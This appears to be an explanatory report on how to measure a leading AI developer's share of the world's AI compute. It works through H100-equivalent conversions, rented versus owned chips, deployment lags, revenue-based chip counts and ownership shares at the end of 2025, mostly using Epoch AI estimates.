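# How much of the world's AI compute the leading AI developer has: measurements and scenario assumptions

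## What a share of world AI compute measures

AI compute is the computing power of the specialised data-centre chips that train and run AI models. A developer's share is the amount it has divided by the world total. Companies seldom disclose exactly which chips they have, so researchers estimate both amounts from sales revenue, electrical capacity, cloud bills and satellite images of data centres.

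At the end of 2025, OpenAI was probably the largest user of AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts its share at 10% to 15% of the compute then running worldwide. Google was the largest owner, with about a quarter of all the AI computing power sold up to that date, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

A developer's compute limits how many experiments and training runs it can carry out at once, and how many copies of a finished model it can run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that a lab with the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips could simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023. Researchers and customers compete for the same chips. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference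 (running a trained model to answer requests or do work).

Those limits depend on the absolute amount of compute. The share shows how a developer's compute compares with everyone else's. It also shows how much the developer could grow by taking over chips that others now use, before further growth requires the industry to make more.

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{AI compute of one developer}}{\text{AI compute of the world}}$$

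To calculate a developer's share of world AI compute, one has to decide whether rented chips count toward the company renting them or the company that owns them, and whether to count chips that haven't been installed yet. One also has to choose between the accumulated stock of chips and a single year's purchases, and find a unit that works for chips of very different speeds.

### The H100-equivalent

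An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor that does huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. Nvidia sells the most, and its recent generations are Hopper, which includes the H100, and Blackwell. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon designs Trainium. Counting chips would be a misleading way to measure compute because some chips are more powerful than others. By late 2025, Nvidia accounted for about half of the AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped, but over 66% of the chips' total computing power, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

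Researchers therefore convert every chip into H100-equivalents, or H100e. They take the chip's rated speed and divide it by the rated speed of the H100, which was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The speed in question is the peak number of operations per second (FLOP/s) on numbers that take up 8 bits of memory each. For the H100 it is 1,979 teraFLOP/s, or 1,979 trillion operations a second. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists its Trainium2 chip at 1,299. The conversion is then one division:

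$$\frac{1{,}299}{1{,}979} \approx 0.66$$

One Trainium2 chip counts as 0.66 H100e. Amazon disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million of these chips by early 2026, or about 920,000 H100e. Among newer chips, Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e and Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell chip, as about 2.5.

Both ratings in the division must be "dense" speeds, because chip makers also advertise higher figures that apply only when a chip can skip zeros. AWS confirms that its Trainium2 figure of about 1,300 teraFLOP/s is dense. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses 8-bit speeds because the major labs now train with 8-bit numbers and they are common in inference. Another width would rarely change the ratios much, since a chip's peak speed usually halves when the number of bits doubles. Trainium2's 16-bit rating, for instance, is 667 teraFLOP/s, about half its 8-bit rating.

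H100e is based on chips' rated performance, but a chip that has to wait for its memory, or for data from other chips, does less work than its rating suggests. This matters more for some jobs than for others. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of rapid AI progress, also counts in H100e and treats processing speed as a strong proxy for inference as well as training. Later measurements weaken that assumption. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A developer whose chips are newer than the world average presumably has a larger share of agentic inference capacity than of H100e.

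### Owned and used compute

A company's owned compute is the chips that belong to it, regardless of who uses them. Epoch AI does not use a strict legal definition of ownership, so it may count a data centre that a technology company owns jointly with outside investors as that company's alone. Chips that a lab uses through a cloud provider count as the provider's, not the lab's.

Used compute means the chips available to a developer for research, training and inference, whether owned or rented. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that a rented chip counts in full even if it sometimes sits idle, and that the estimates do not model how busy the chips are.

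Amazon owns Project Rainier, a data center campus in Indiana that had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is its only or main user. The chips therefore count toward Amazon's total in a table of owners and toward Anthropic's in a table of users. Either table can divide up the world's chips without overlap, but mixing rows from the two can count the same chips twice.

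According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), five American companies and divisions probably had the most compute available to them in 2025 and 2026. All five are frontier developers, meaning they build the most capable general AI models.

- OpenAI rents nearly all of its compute, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI.
- Anthropic also rents, mainly from Amazon and Google.
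- Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, sits inside Google and shares its chips with Google's cloud customers and with products such as search and advertising.
- Meta Superintelligence Labs draws on the chips of Meta, which also needs them to choose the posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram.
- SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, mainly uses the chips of its parent, SpaceX, at the two Colossus sites near Memphis, Tennessee.

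Chips can pass from one developer to another without being sold. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e. SpaceX still owns those chips, but they now count as compute used by Anthropic rather than by SpaceXAI.

Some chips are hard to assign to a developer even with these definitions. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own cloud customers, and OpenAI neither pays for that capacity nor controls it. Amazon and Google also run Claude for their cloud customers, but Anthropic pays for the chips and books all the revenue. Epoch AI follows the companies' own accounting, so it leaves the Microsoft chips out of OpenAI's total and includes the Claude chips in Anthropic's. Counting these chips differently could change either developer's figure by 10% to 25%. A stricter rule that counted only chips a developer could switch from serving customers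 to research would probably lower Anthropic's figure.

### Sold and operational stock

The denominator, world AI compute, starts from a count of chips sold. The sold stock is every AI chip sold up to a given date, and the operational stock is the part that is installed and running. In practice, the world figure covers chips from the largest designers, which account for the large majority of the total.

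The gap between the two stocks arises because Nvidia and other vendors record a sale when they deliver the hardware, often to a firm that assembles servers rather than to the company that will run them. The servers must then be built, shipped and installed. The time from recorded sale to first use is the deployment lag, and good data on it are scarce. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that about three months passed between delivery and the first income from a chip, and by late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks". Technical problems can also lengthen the lag across the whole industry, as in early 2025, when overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations for months.

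A lag of a few months between the sale of chips and their use matters because the world's stock of AI compute is growing so fast. It tripled in 2025, or grew by roughly a third every quarter. About 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, but only about 16 million were running if the lag is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two. OpenAI's range of 10% to 15% comes largely from this uncertainty. Dividing its running chips by all chips sold would give less than 9%, which is too low because the total includes chips that aren't running yet. Google's 25% share is less sensitive to the lag because it compares chips sold to Google with chips sold to everyone. If Google installs its chips about as fast as other buyers do, the lag reduces both numbers by about the same proportion and the share barely changes.

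Applying the same lag to all chips is a simplification. Epoch AI gives a deliberately extreme example in which two-thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and the rest start running almost immediately. With 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and about 6.7 million a year earlier, a uniform one-year lag would put the running stock at 6.7 million. The true figure in this example would be about 11 million, because a third of the chips sold during 2025 would already be running. In a fast-growing market, a uniform lag can therefore understate the world total and so overstate every developer's share of it.

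### Stock and additions

The stock is all the compute that has built up by a date, and additions are what comes online within a period. A company's share of one can be quite different from its share of the other. OpenAI went from under 400,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to about 1.74 million a year later, so close to four-fifths of its compute came online in 2025, compared with about two-thirds for the world as a whole. Its share of the additions in 2025 was therefore about a sixth higher than its share of the stock at the end of the year, and quoting the share of additions as a share of the stock would overstate the company's position.

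Growth rates can also refer to either new additions or the total stock. Epoch AI calculates that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while the tripling in 2025 refers to the stock. The stock estimates don't subtract chips that wear out, but the error is probably small because so much of the total is only a year or two old.

### Power as a measure of compute

Developers that disclose their size usually give it in gigawatts. OpenAI, for example, has put its capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.9 GW. Such a figure can refer to any of four levels that Epoch AI distinguishes, each including the one before: the chips, the servers, all the computing equipment in the building, and the whole facility with its cooling, lighting and electrical losses. IT power is the peak draw of all the computing equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power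 to IT power, and it cannot be below 1. Across 96 large AI data centres, Epoch AI finds 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power, a ratio of about 1.3.

OpenAI did not specify what its 1.9 GW figure covers. Epoch AI treats it as IT power, which is the usual industry convention and fits a separate estimate based on OpenAI's cloud spending. If the figure covers whole facilities instead, OpenAI's estimated compute would be up to 30% lower, and its share of world AI compute would also be lower.

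Gigawatts do not convert to H100e at a fixed rate either, because some chips do more computation per watt. A megawatt of IT power yields about 754 H100e from Trainium2 chips, compared with about 977 from the mix of Nvidia chips and TPUs that Epoch AI assumes for the rest of Anthropic's fleet. Two developers with the same electrical capacity could therefore differ by more than a fifth in compute, so a developer's share of the world's AI power is only a rough guide to its share of AI compute.

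### Three meanings of "leading developer"

The phrase "leading AI developer" can mean the company that owns the most chips, the one that uses the most, or the one that makes the best model. Google clearly owned the most chips at the end of 2025, but it was less clear which company used the most. The central estimates in Epoch AI's launch article are 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI and 1.58 million for Google DeepMind. The 90% intervals, which the estimators think have a 90% chance of containing the true values, overlap substantially, so DeepMind may have been ahead.

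The company with the most chips does not necessarily have the best model. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on the index of model capabilities in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic had probably ranked third in compute at the end of 2025, with about two-thirds as much as OpenAI. It added a great deal of compute over the next eleven months, which weakens the comparison, but Google had far more compute and still did not lead the index.

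The share of operational compute that a lab uses is the most informative of these measures for judging what the lab can do, because a chip's owner cannot run its own experiments on the chip while a tenant is using it. Ownership matters more over the longer run, since an owner can decline to renew a lease. AI 2027's forecast also distinguishes owners from end-users.

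## Counting the world's AI chips

There is no public register of AI chips, so researchers work out the world total mainly from what the sellers earn. The research group Epoch AI publishes the fullest count. It covers six designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese company. Where a designer reports its revenue from AI chips, the calculation for each chip model is:

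$$\text{H100e} = \frac{\text{AI chip revenue} \times \text{model's share of it}}{\text{average price of the model}} \times \frac{\text{speed of the model}}{\text{speed of the H100}}$$

Nvidia comes closest to reporting the inputs to this formula. Its sales also affect the result most, since it had sold over 13 million of the roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025.

### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

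Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter, split into compute and networking. From February to October 2025 this revenue was $131.4 billion, including $111 billion from compute. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the chip-sales data uses only the compute figure, and assumes that 95% to 99% of it came from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services.

Nvidia does not consistently publish sales by model, but its executives give many details when they present quarterly results. They said Blackwell chips brought in $11 billion in the quarter ending in January 2025 and nearly 70% of compute revenue the next quarter. By the quarter ending in October, two-thirds of Blackwell revenue came from the B300, an upgraded version with more memory.

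Prices are harder to establish, because Nvidia apparently no longer publishes list prices for its best AI chips and large buyers negotiate their own prices. Most Blackwell chips go into racks of 72. HSBC analysts estimated that a rack of B300s sells for $3 million, or about $42,000 per chip, while Apple reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million per rack. Part of that money pays for networking equipment, which Nvidia books separately, and part can go to other companies that assemble the servers. Epoch AI estimates a price of $38,000 to $49,000 for each B300.

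For example, in its January 2026 run of the model, Epoch AI estimated that buyers spent about $23.3 billion on B300s between July and September 2025. At an average of $43,000 each, that comes to about 541,000 chips. Each B300 has about 2.53 times the rated speed of an H100, so they count as 1.37 million H100e.

| Nvidia chip, Q3 2025 | Spending | Average price | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
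| B300 | $23.3 billion | $43,000 | 541,100 | 2.53 | 1,367,000 |
| B200 | $12.8 billion | $37,000 | 347,000 | 2.53 | 876,800 |
| H100 and H200 | $3.2 billion | $25,000 | 126,800 | 1 | 126,800 |
| H20 (made for China) | $0.2 billion | $12,000 | 17,200 | 0.15 | 2,600 |
| Total | $39.5 billion | | 1,032,100 | | 2,373,200 |

These figures are approximate. The 90% interval for the B300 alone runs from about 461,000 to 638,000 chips. Because Nvidia's financial quarters end in late July and late October, Epoch AI also has to assume that sales were spread evenly within each quarter to fit them to the calendar.

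The estimate depends on how revenue is split between chip models as well as on price. A billion dollars buys about 40,000 H100e as H100s but about 59,000 as B300s, so assigning revenue to the wrong generation changes the total even when the revenue figure is right.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. (His slide gave 6 million for Blackwell, but it counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.) Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. If Huang's numbers are exact, the model has about 300,000 Hopper chips too many and 460,000 Blackwell chips too few. It would therefore understate the world total by around 0.9 million H100e, or roughly 5% of what the industry had sold by then, which is a small error for an estimate that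 relies so heavily on second-hand reports of prices.

### Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei

Google designs its TPUs but buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that handles the physical design and orders the manufacturing. The count therefore uses Broadcom's accounts instead of Google's. In its 2025 financial year, Broadcom had about $20 billion in revenue from AI chips and networking. Its executives have said that custom AI chips make up about 65% of this, or $13 billion, and Epoch AI attributes around $12 billion of that to Google.

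Broadcom does not disclose what Google pays per chip either. Epoch AI adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, and then applies an estimate of Broadcom's profit margin. With a margin of 60%, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 to make sells for:

$$\frac{\$1{,}000}{1 - 0.6} = \$2{,}500$$

This puts the TPUv6e at about $4,100 and the newer TPUv7 at about $12,000. Outside estimates for the TPUv7 range from $8,000 to $13,000.

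The least certain input is which TPU models Broadcom was making in each quarter. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions after talking to experts, mainly to reflect faster switches to new TPU models. According to its *Changelog*, the revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5% but their estimated computing power by 36%.

Amazon makes Trainium for its own data centres and rents out the computing power, so there is no chip revenue to divide by a price per chip. Epoch AI first estimated 2.5 million chips, using satellite images and company statements about the Project Rainier sites and rough guesses about how much of Amazon's Trainium2 stock those sites held. In February 2026 Amazon announced that it had "1.4 million chips landed", and Epoch AI cut its figure to match. The original estimate was almost 80% too high, which is a reason to be cautious about other estimates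 that scale up from a few known data centres.

AMD reports a single revenue figure for a division that sells both its Instinct AI chips and ordinary server processors. It has said Instinct brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but doesn't regularly disclose the split. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI attributes 40% to 53% of the division's $4.34 billion to Instinct. Dividing that revenue by estimated prices gives about 114,000 chips, or 203,000 H100e.

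Epoch AI relies on other analysts' counts of Huawei's Ascend chips, which vary widely. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 chips and the brokerage Bernstein 700,000, while the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely within China. Epoch AI uses 800,000, or about 530,000 H100e. Using the Commerce Department's figure instead would lower the world total by only about 2%. Cambricon hardly affects the total because it sold only about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025, each equivalent to roughly a quarter of an H100.

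For the third quarter of 2025, these methods give about 800,000 H100e for Google, 210,000 for Amazon (using the corrected Trainium2 count), 200,000 for AMD and 130,000 for Huawei. With Nvidia's 2.37 million, the five companies sold about 3.7 million H100e in three months, and Nvidia accounted for just under two-thirds of that.

Epoch AI runs most of these calculations thousands of times with different plausible inputs to see how much the results vary. Its 90% intervals for individual chips and quarters mostly span a factor of about two. The world total should be proportionally more certain because some of the errors cancel, but errors that affect many quarters in the same direction, such as a wrong assumption about Nvidia's prices, will not cancel.

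### World totals and growth

Epoch AI's first release of the data put the total at more than 15 million H100e. The release came on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* says the chips would draw over 10 GW, not counting the rest of the servers or the buildings. The later figure of about 20 million is higher mostly because it runs to the end of 2025, while the January release could use Nvidia's results only up to late October. Later corrections for Google and Amazon nearly cancelled out, adding about 0.8 million H100e and removing about 0.7 million.

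Estimates of growth depend on the period measured. In early 2026 Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly sales since 2022 and found growth of 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That average includes the rush for H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI has since found that quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year from 2024 onwards. Some signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between chip generations. Nvidia had not booked any sales of Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, by the end of July 2026.

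Two trends account for most of the recent growth. The hyperscalers have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, and a dollar has historically bought about 30% more AI compute each year. Together, these imply growth of about 2.2-fold a year (1.7 × 1.3), near the lower end of the two- to threefold range that Epoch AI expected for 2026.

More powerful chips can raise total compute even when the number of chips barely changes. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that it shipped about 780,000 in the same quarter of 2025, with the 2026 shipments providing about two and a half times as much compute. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that Broadcom's AI chip revenue also rose, to $16.7 billion in its third financial quarter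 of 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier.

A little over 50 million H100e is a reasonable central estimate of the total sold worldwide by the end of 2026. The industry sold about 13.3 million H100e during 2025. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times as large, they will add about 33 million and bring the total to about 53 million. Applying the 2.6-fold annual growth in world capacity that Epoch AI reported in November 2026 to the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 gives 52 million. The two calculations use much of the same sales data, so their agreement is only weak confirmation.

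### From sold chips to running chips

The operational stock is smaller, because of the deployment lag. If every chip takes the same time *L* to go from recorded sale to first use, then the operational stock today equals the sold stock at a time *L* ago:

$$\text{operational stock}(t) = \text{sold stock}(t - L)$$

The earlier figures of 16 million and 12 million H100e for the end of 2025 are therefore the stocks sold by the end of September and the end of June, respectively. The industry sold roughly 4 million H100e in each of the last two quarters of 2025, so the main uncertainty is how much of that hardware was running by the end of the year.

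CoreWeave took a few weeks to install its hardware in late 2025, which suggests that the shorter lag is more accurate. But CoreWeave measures from the day the hardware arrives, so the full lag from Nvidia's recorded sale is probably longer. CoreWeave also specialises in AI data centres and may install chips faster than most buyers.

Overheating racks delayed GB200 installations in early 2025. This is weaker evidence for a long lag at the end of the year, because delays of a few months would have reduced the compute running that spring and summer but left owners time to install those chips by December. The delays mainly show that the lag can grow suddenly when a new generation of chips arrives, which could happen again with Rubin.

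Epoch AI's model of OpenAI's compute assumes a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters, with a median of about one quarter. If the same one-quarter lag applies to the whole world, the best single figure for the end of 2025 is 16 million H100e. For the end of 2026, a one-quarter lag would reduce the projected 52 million to about 41 million, and a two-quarter lag to about 32 million.

A single lag does not suit every chip designer because their sales figures do not all record the same moment. Nvidia and Broadcom record revenue before the chips are installed. Amazon said 1.4 million of its chips had "landed", which could mean that they had arrived or that they were already working. If they were already working, subtracting a quarter's worth of Trainium2 wrongly removes about 200,000 H100e from the total, which is only about 1% of the world's operational stock.

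### What the count leaves out

If a developer's own figure is right, its calculated share will be too high when the world total omits chips and too low when the total includes chips that no longer work. Most of the known gaps are small compared with the effect of the deployment lag, which is 4 million to 8 million H100e.

The largest gap in Epoch AI's count is probably chips from designers it doesn't track. Meta has deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Microsoft has Maia, Intel sells Gaudi, and start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq make other chips. Epoch AI thinks these chips together probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI compute. If they account for the full 10%, a counted total of 20 million should be about 22 million, and a calculated share of 12% should be 10.8%. The effect on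 Meta's share is less clear, because its own chips are missing from both its compute and the world's.

The count also omits Amazon's Trainium3 chips. Amazon released them in December 2025 without saying how many it had made, and Epoch AI chose not to guess. The bank Morgan Stanley had forecast in February 2025 that about 180,000 would be produced that year.

The data start in 2022 for Nvidia, late 2022 for Google and 2024 for most of the others, but chips from before then would add little to the total. Nvidia's sales in all of 2022 came to only about 270,000 H100e, little more than 1% of the stock at the end of 2025. Chips from earlier years would add less because sales were smaller and the chips were slower.

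The total still includes retired chips, which pushes the share in the other direction. Epoch AI thinks chips typically last three to six years. Nvidia and Google together sold about 1.6 million H100e in 2022 and 2023. Even if all of those chips had stopped working by the end of 2025, the sold stock would fall by only about 8%. Many of them are probably still in service, so the actual error should be smaller.

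The world total already includes most smuggled chips, because Nvidia records the revenue wherever its chips end up. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Trade records suggest that some came through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling makes it harder to tell who has the chips, but it has little effect on the world total, or on an American developer's share of it if that developer's own compute is known.

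### Checks from other data

A fully independent world total would have to come from something other than chip sales. The scenario *AI 2027* includes a world total, but it is a projection. The closest thing to an independent count is Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which surveys individual data centres using satellite images, permits and company statements. In September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute, which is too little to confirm the total.

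Estimates of chip sales can also be checked against manufacturing capacity. Advanced AI chips need specialised memory and packaging, and factories have limited capacity to supply them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for a separate dataset on chip components describes estimates of how much of that capacity Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. This could reveal a large overcount, since the industry cannot have sold more chips than it had the parts to build. But these estimates start from the same chip-sales estimates, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that any errors in them carry through.

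ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a separate estimate for China of 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. It counts legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's figures imply about 2 million, since its median estimate for smuggled chips is roughly a third of China's total. Epoch AI also finds from customs records that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, which again is about 2 million out of 20 million. ChinaTalk's higher figure includes rented chips located in other countries, so the two estimates are compatible. They support Epoch AI's figure for China, which has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, but the estimate for the rest of the world still depends largely on Nvidia's revenue and chip prices.

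## Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) estimates who owns the world's AI chips by taking Epoch AI's count of chips sold and dividing each designer's chips among the likely buyers. Assigning them is easy when a company designs chips for its own use. It is harder for Nvidia, which supplied about two-thirds of the world's AI compute and sells to many customers.

### Dividing up Nvidia's sales

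Nvidia's regulatory filings give the revenue shares of its largest customers without naming them, and many of these customers assemble servers for other companies. When presenting quarterly results for most of 2025, Nvidia's executives said "large cloud service providers" accounted for about half of data-centre revenue. Epoch AI takes this to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and assumes it includes chips they bought through server assemblers. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia said its top five customers, which also include Meta, made up slightly over 50%. This larger group had about the same percentage, so the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's sales had fallen.

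To split the total between companies, Epoch AI relies on outside analysts. Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025, Meta for 9.3%, Amazon for 7.5% and Google for 5.6%. The research firm Omdia counted chips instead. It estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. Epoch AI averages the two sources and converts the results into shares of data-centre revenue, which was about 88% of Nvidia's total. Meta's average of 9.5%, for example, becomes:

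$$\frac{9.5\%}{0.88} \approx 11\%$$

Epoch AI found no newer public estimates for 2025, so it checked the 2024 shares against the companies' capital spending. If Meta had still been buying 11% of Nvidia's output, Nvidia chips would have been a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in 2025. That is unlikely, because the spending was growing quickly, probably due to AI. So Epoch AI raised Meta's share to about 13%. It left Microsoft at 21% and raised Amazon and Google to about 9% each.

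Oracle's share is less certain because few analysts cover its chip purchases. Its capital spending was about half of Meta's ($35 billion against $72 billion), but Oracle leases its data centres and says the "vast majority" of its spending goes on computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle accounts for 7% to 8% of Nvidia's sales.

Capital spending is a poor guide to how many Nvidia chips Google and Amazon buy, because both also spend heavily on their own chips and Amazon builds warehouses too. The main evidence that they kept buying from Nvidia is a January 2025 report by The Information that each had ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks. Ten billion dollars would be about 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the year. Buyers cancelled or delayed some of these orders when the racks overheated.

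A share of revenue also has to be adjusted for price. According to SemiAnalysis, hyperscalers pay 5% to 10% less for servers than smaller cloud companies do. If hyperscalers make up half the market and get a 10% discount, the number of chips they get per dollar, relative to the average buyer, is:

$$\frac{1 - 0.5 \times 0.10}{1 - 0.10} \approx 1.06$$

With a 5% discount, the factor is about 1.03. In the third quarter of 2025, for example, Nvidia sold about 2.37 million H100e, leaving out the H20s it made for China. Meta's 13% would be about 308,000 H100e, and the discount raises that to between 317,000 and 327,000.

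More direct evidence is available for two smaller owners. CoreWeave said it had 250,000 chips at the end of 2024, and it reported its electrical capacity every quarter in 2025. Epoch AI uses these figures to estimate that CoreWeave owned about 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025, of which 781,000 were running. At typical rental prices, the running chips would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion in revenue that CoreWeave reported. This is a useful check because the estimate doesn't use CoreWeave's revenue.

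Epoch AI estimates SpaceX's compute at about 550,000 H100e by adding up the capacity of the two Colossus sites. This may be too low because it mostly leaves out chips that SpaceX had received but not yet installed.

### Custom chips

Epoch AI assigns custom chips to the hyperscaler that designed them, so every Trainium counts as Amazon's and, through 2025, every TPU counts as Google's. It assigns Huawei's chips to Chinese companies as a group. AMD's chips, like Nvidia's, have to be divided among several large customers. Omdia estimated that Meta bought about half of AMD's main AI chip in 2024 and Microsoft about 30%. Epoch AI applies these shares to 2025 with a wide range (30% to 60% for Meta), but AMD sells too few chips for the uncertainty to change either company's total much.

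The rule for TPUs no longer applies in 2026 because Google is not their only owner. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth of TPUv7 chips from Broadcom. Epoch AI thinks few or none arrived before the end of 2025, so the estimate of Google's share at that date is still sound.

Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, has spoken of supplying Anthropic with 1 GW of TPUs in 2026. At about 1.7 kilowatts per chip, that is roughly 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e. If Anthropic owns all of them by the end of the year, counting them as Google's would overstate Google's share of the world's sold stock by two to three percentage points.

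Anthropic may not own all of these chips, however. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* describes the gigawatt of capacity for 2026 as part of an agreement with Google Cloud, which would normally mean Anthropic is renting the chips. Broadcom is due to supply about another 3.5 GW from 2027.

Google has also started selling TPUs itself. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* reports that Google sells complete systems for customers' own data centres and supplies a cloud joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone. Morgan Stanley expects Google to sell 0.3 GW of TPU systems in the second half of 2026 and 3.2 GW in 2027. For those years, the number of TPUs will no longer be a measure of how much compute Google owns. The change may go beyond TPUs. Millward (2026) reports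 in *Broadcom Q3 Results* that Broadcom's CEO, Hock Tan, sees OpenAI and Anthropic turning into hyperscalers.

### Shares at the end of 2025

Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, or a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022. TPUs made up more than three-quarters of Google's total. Estimates for the next four owners come from *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (Network World, April 2026), which reported on Epoch AI's data.

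| Owner | AI compute owned, end of 2025 (H100e) | Share of the 20 million sold |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12–13% |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| SpaceX | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | just over 1 million | 5% |
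| Chinese companies, smuggled chips | 0.66 million | 3% |
| Everyone else | about 2.6 million | 13% |

The 90% interval for Google's TPUs is 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100e. If the table's other figures are right, that range puts Google's share between about 22% and 27%. Even at the low end, Google would lead Microsoft by a wide margin.

The ranking of Amazon and Meta is much less certain. Nvidia sold about 9 million H100e in 2025, and moving 1.5% of those sales from Amazon to Meta would close the gap. Epoch AI has put Meta's share at "roughly 10%", close to the table's 11%.

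Even when two owners' intervals overlap, the owner with the lower estimate may not be a plausible leader. Epoch AI notes that part of the uncertainty is about the total number of Nvidia chips. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI estimates, Microsoft and Meta both own more, and their order stays the same.

Counting only official purchases, all Chinese companies together had less AI compute than any one of Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta. Adding the median estimate for smuggled chips brings China's share to 8–10%, excluding chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

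"Everyone else" is mostly smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. Many take part in what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects that governments outside the US promote but companies usually own. These projects brought in about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. "Everyone else" also includes research laboratories and businesses that buy their own chips, such as Tesla, which said it had 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025.

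### The hyperscalers' combined share

Epoch AI's figures for the five American hyperscalers' combined share of the world's AI compute have changed since April 2026. Network World reported "more than 60%" that month, and Epoch AI's newsletter put the share at about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's later analysis puts it at 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024.

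The difference probably comes from an error in the world total. On 15 April 2026, Epoch AI corrected a mistake that had counted about 1 million H100e twice, once as Oracle's and again under "Other". The five companies' own holdings in the table add up to about 14.25 million H100e. Dividing by the total before and after the correction gives:

$$\frac{14.25}{21} \approx 68\% \qquad\qquad \frac{14.25}{20} \approx 71\%$$

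The older descriptions all match the 68% figure, so 71% is the one to use. The difference between them does not mean that the hyperscalers bought more chips. The rise from 63% to 71% can be read as a trend, because Epoch AI calculated both figures in the same analysis. That trend may not last, since Nvidia said that customers other than hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026.

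Epoch AI also estimates, from customs records, that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States. This figure is easy to confuse with the 71%, which measures who owns the chips rather than where they are. American hyperscalers also have data centres abroad, and other companies own chips in the United States.

### The largest share that one company has held

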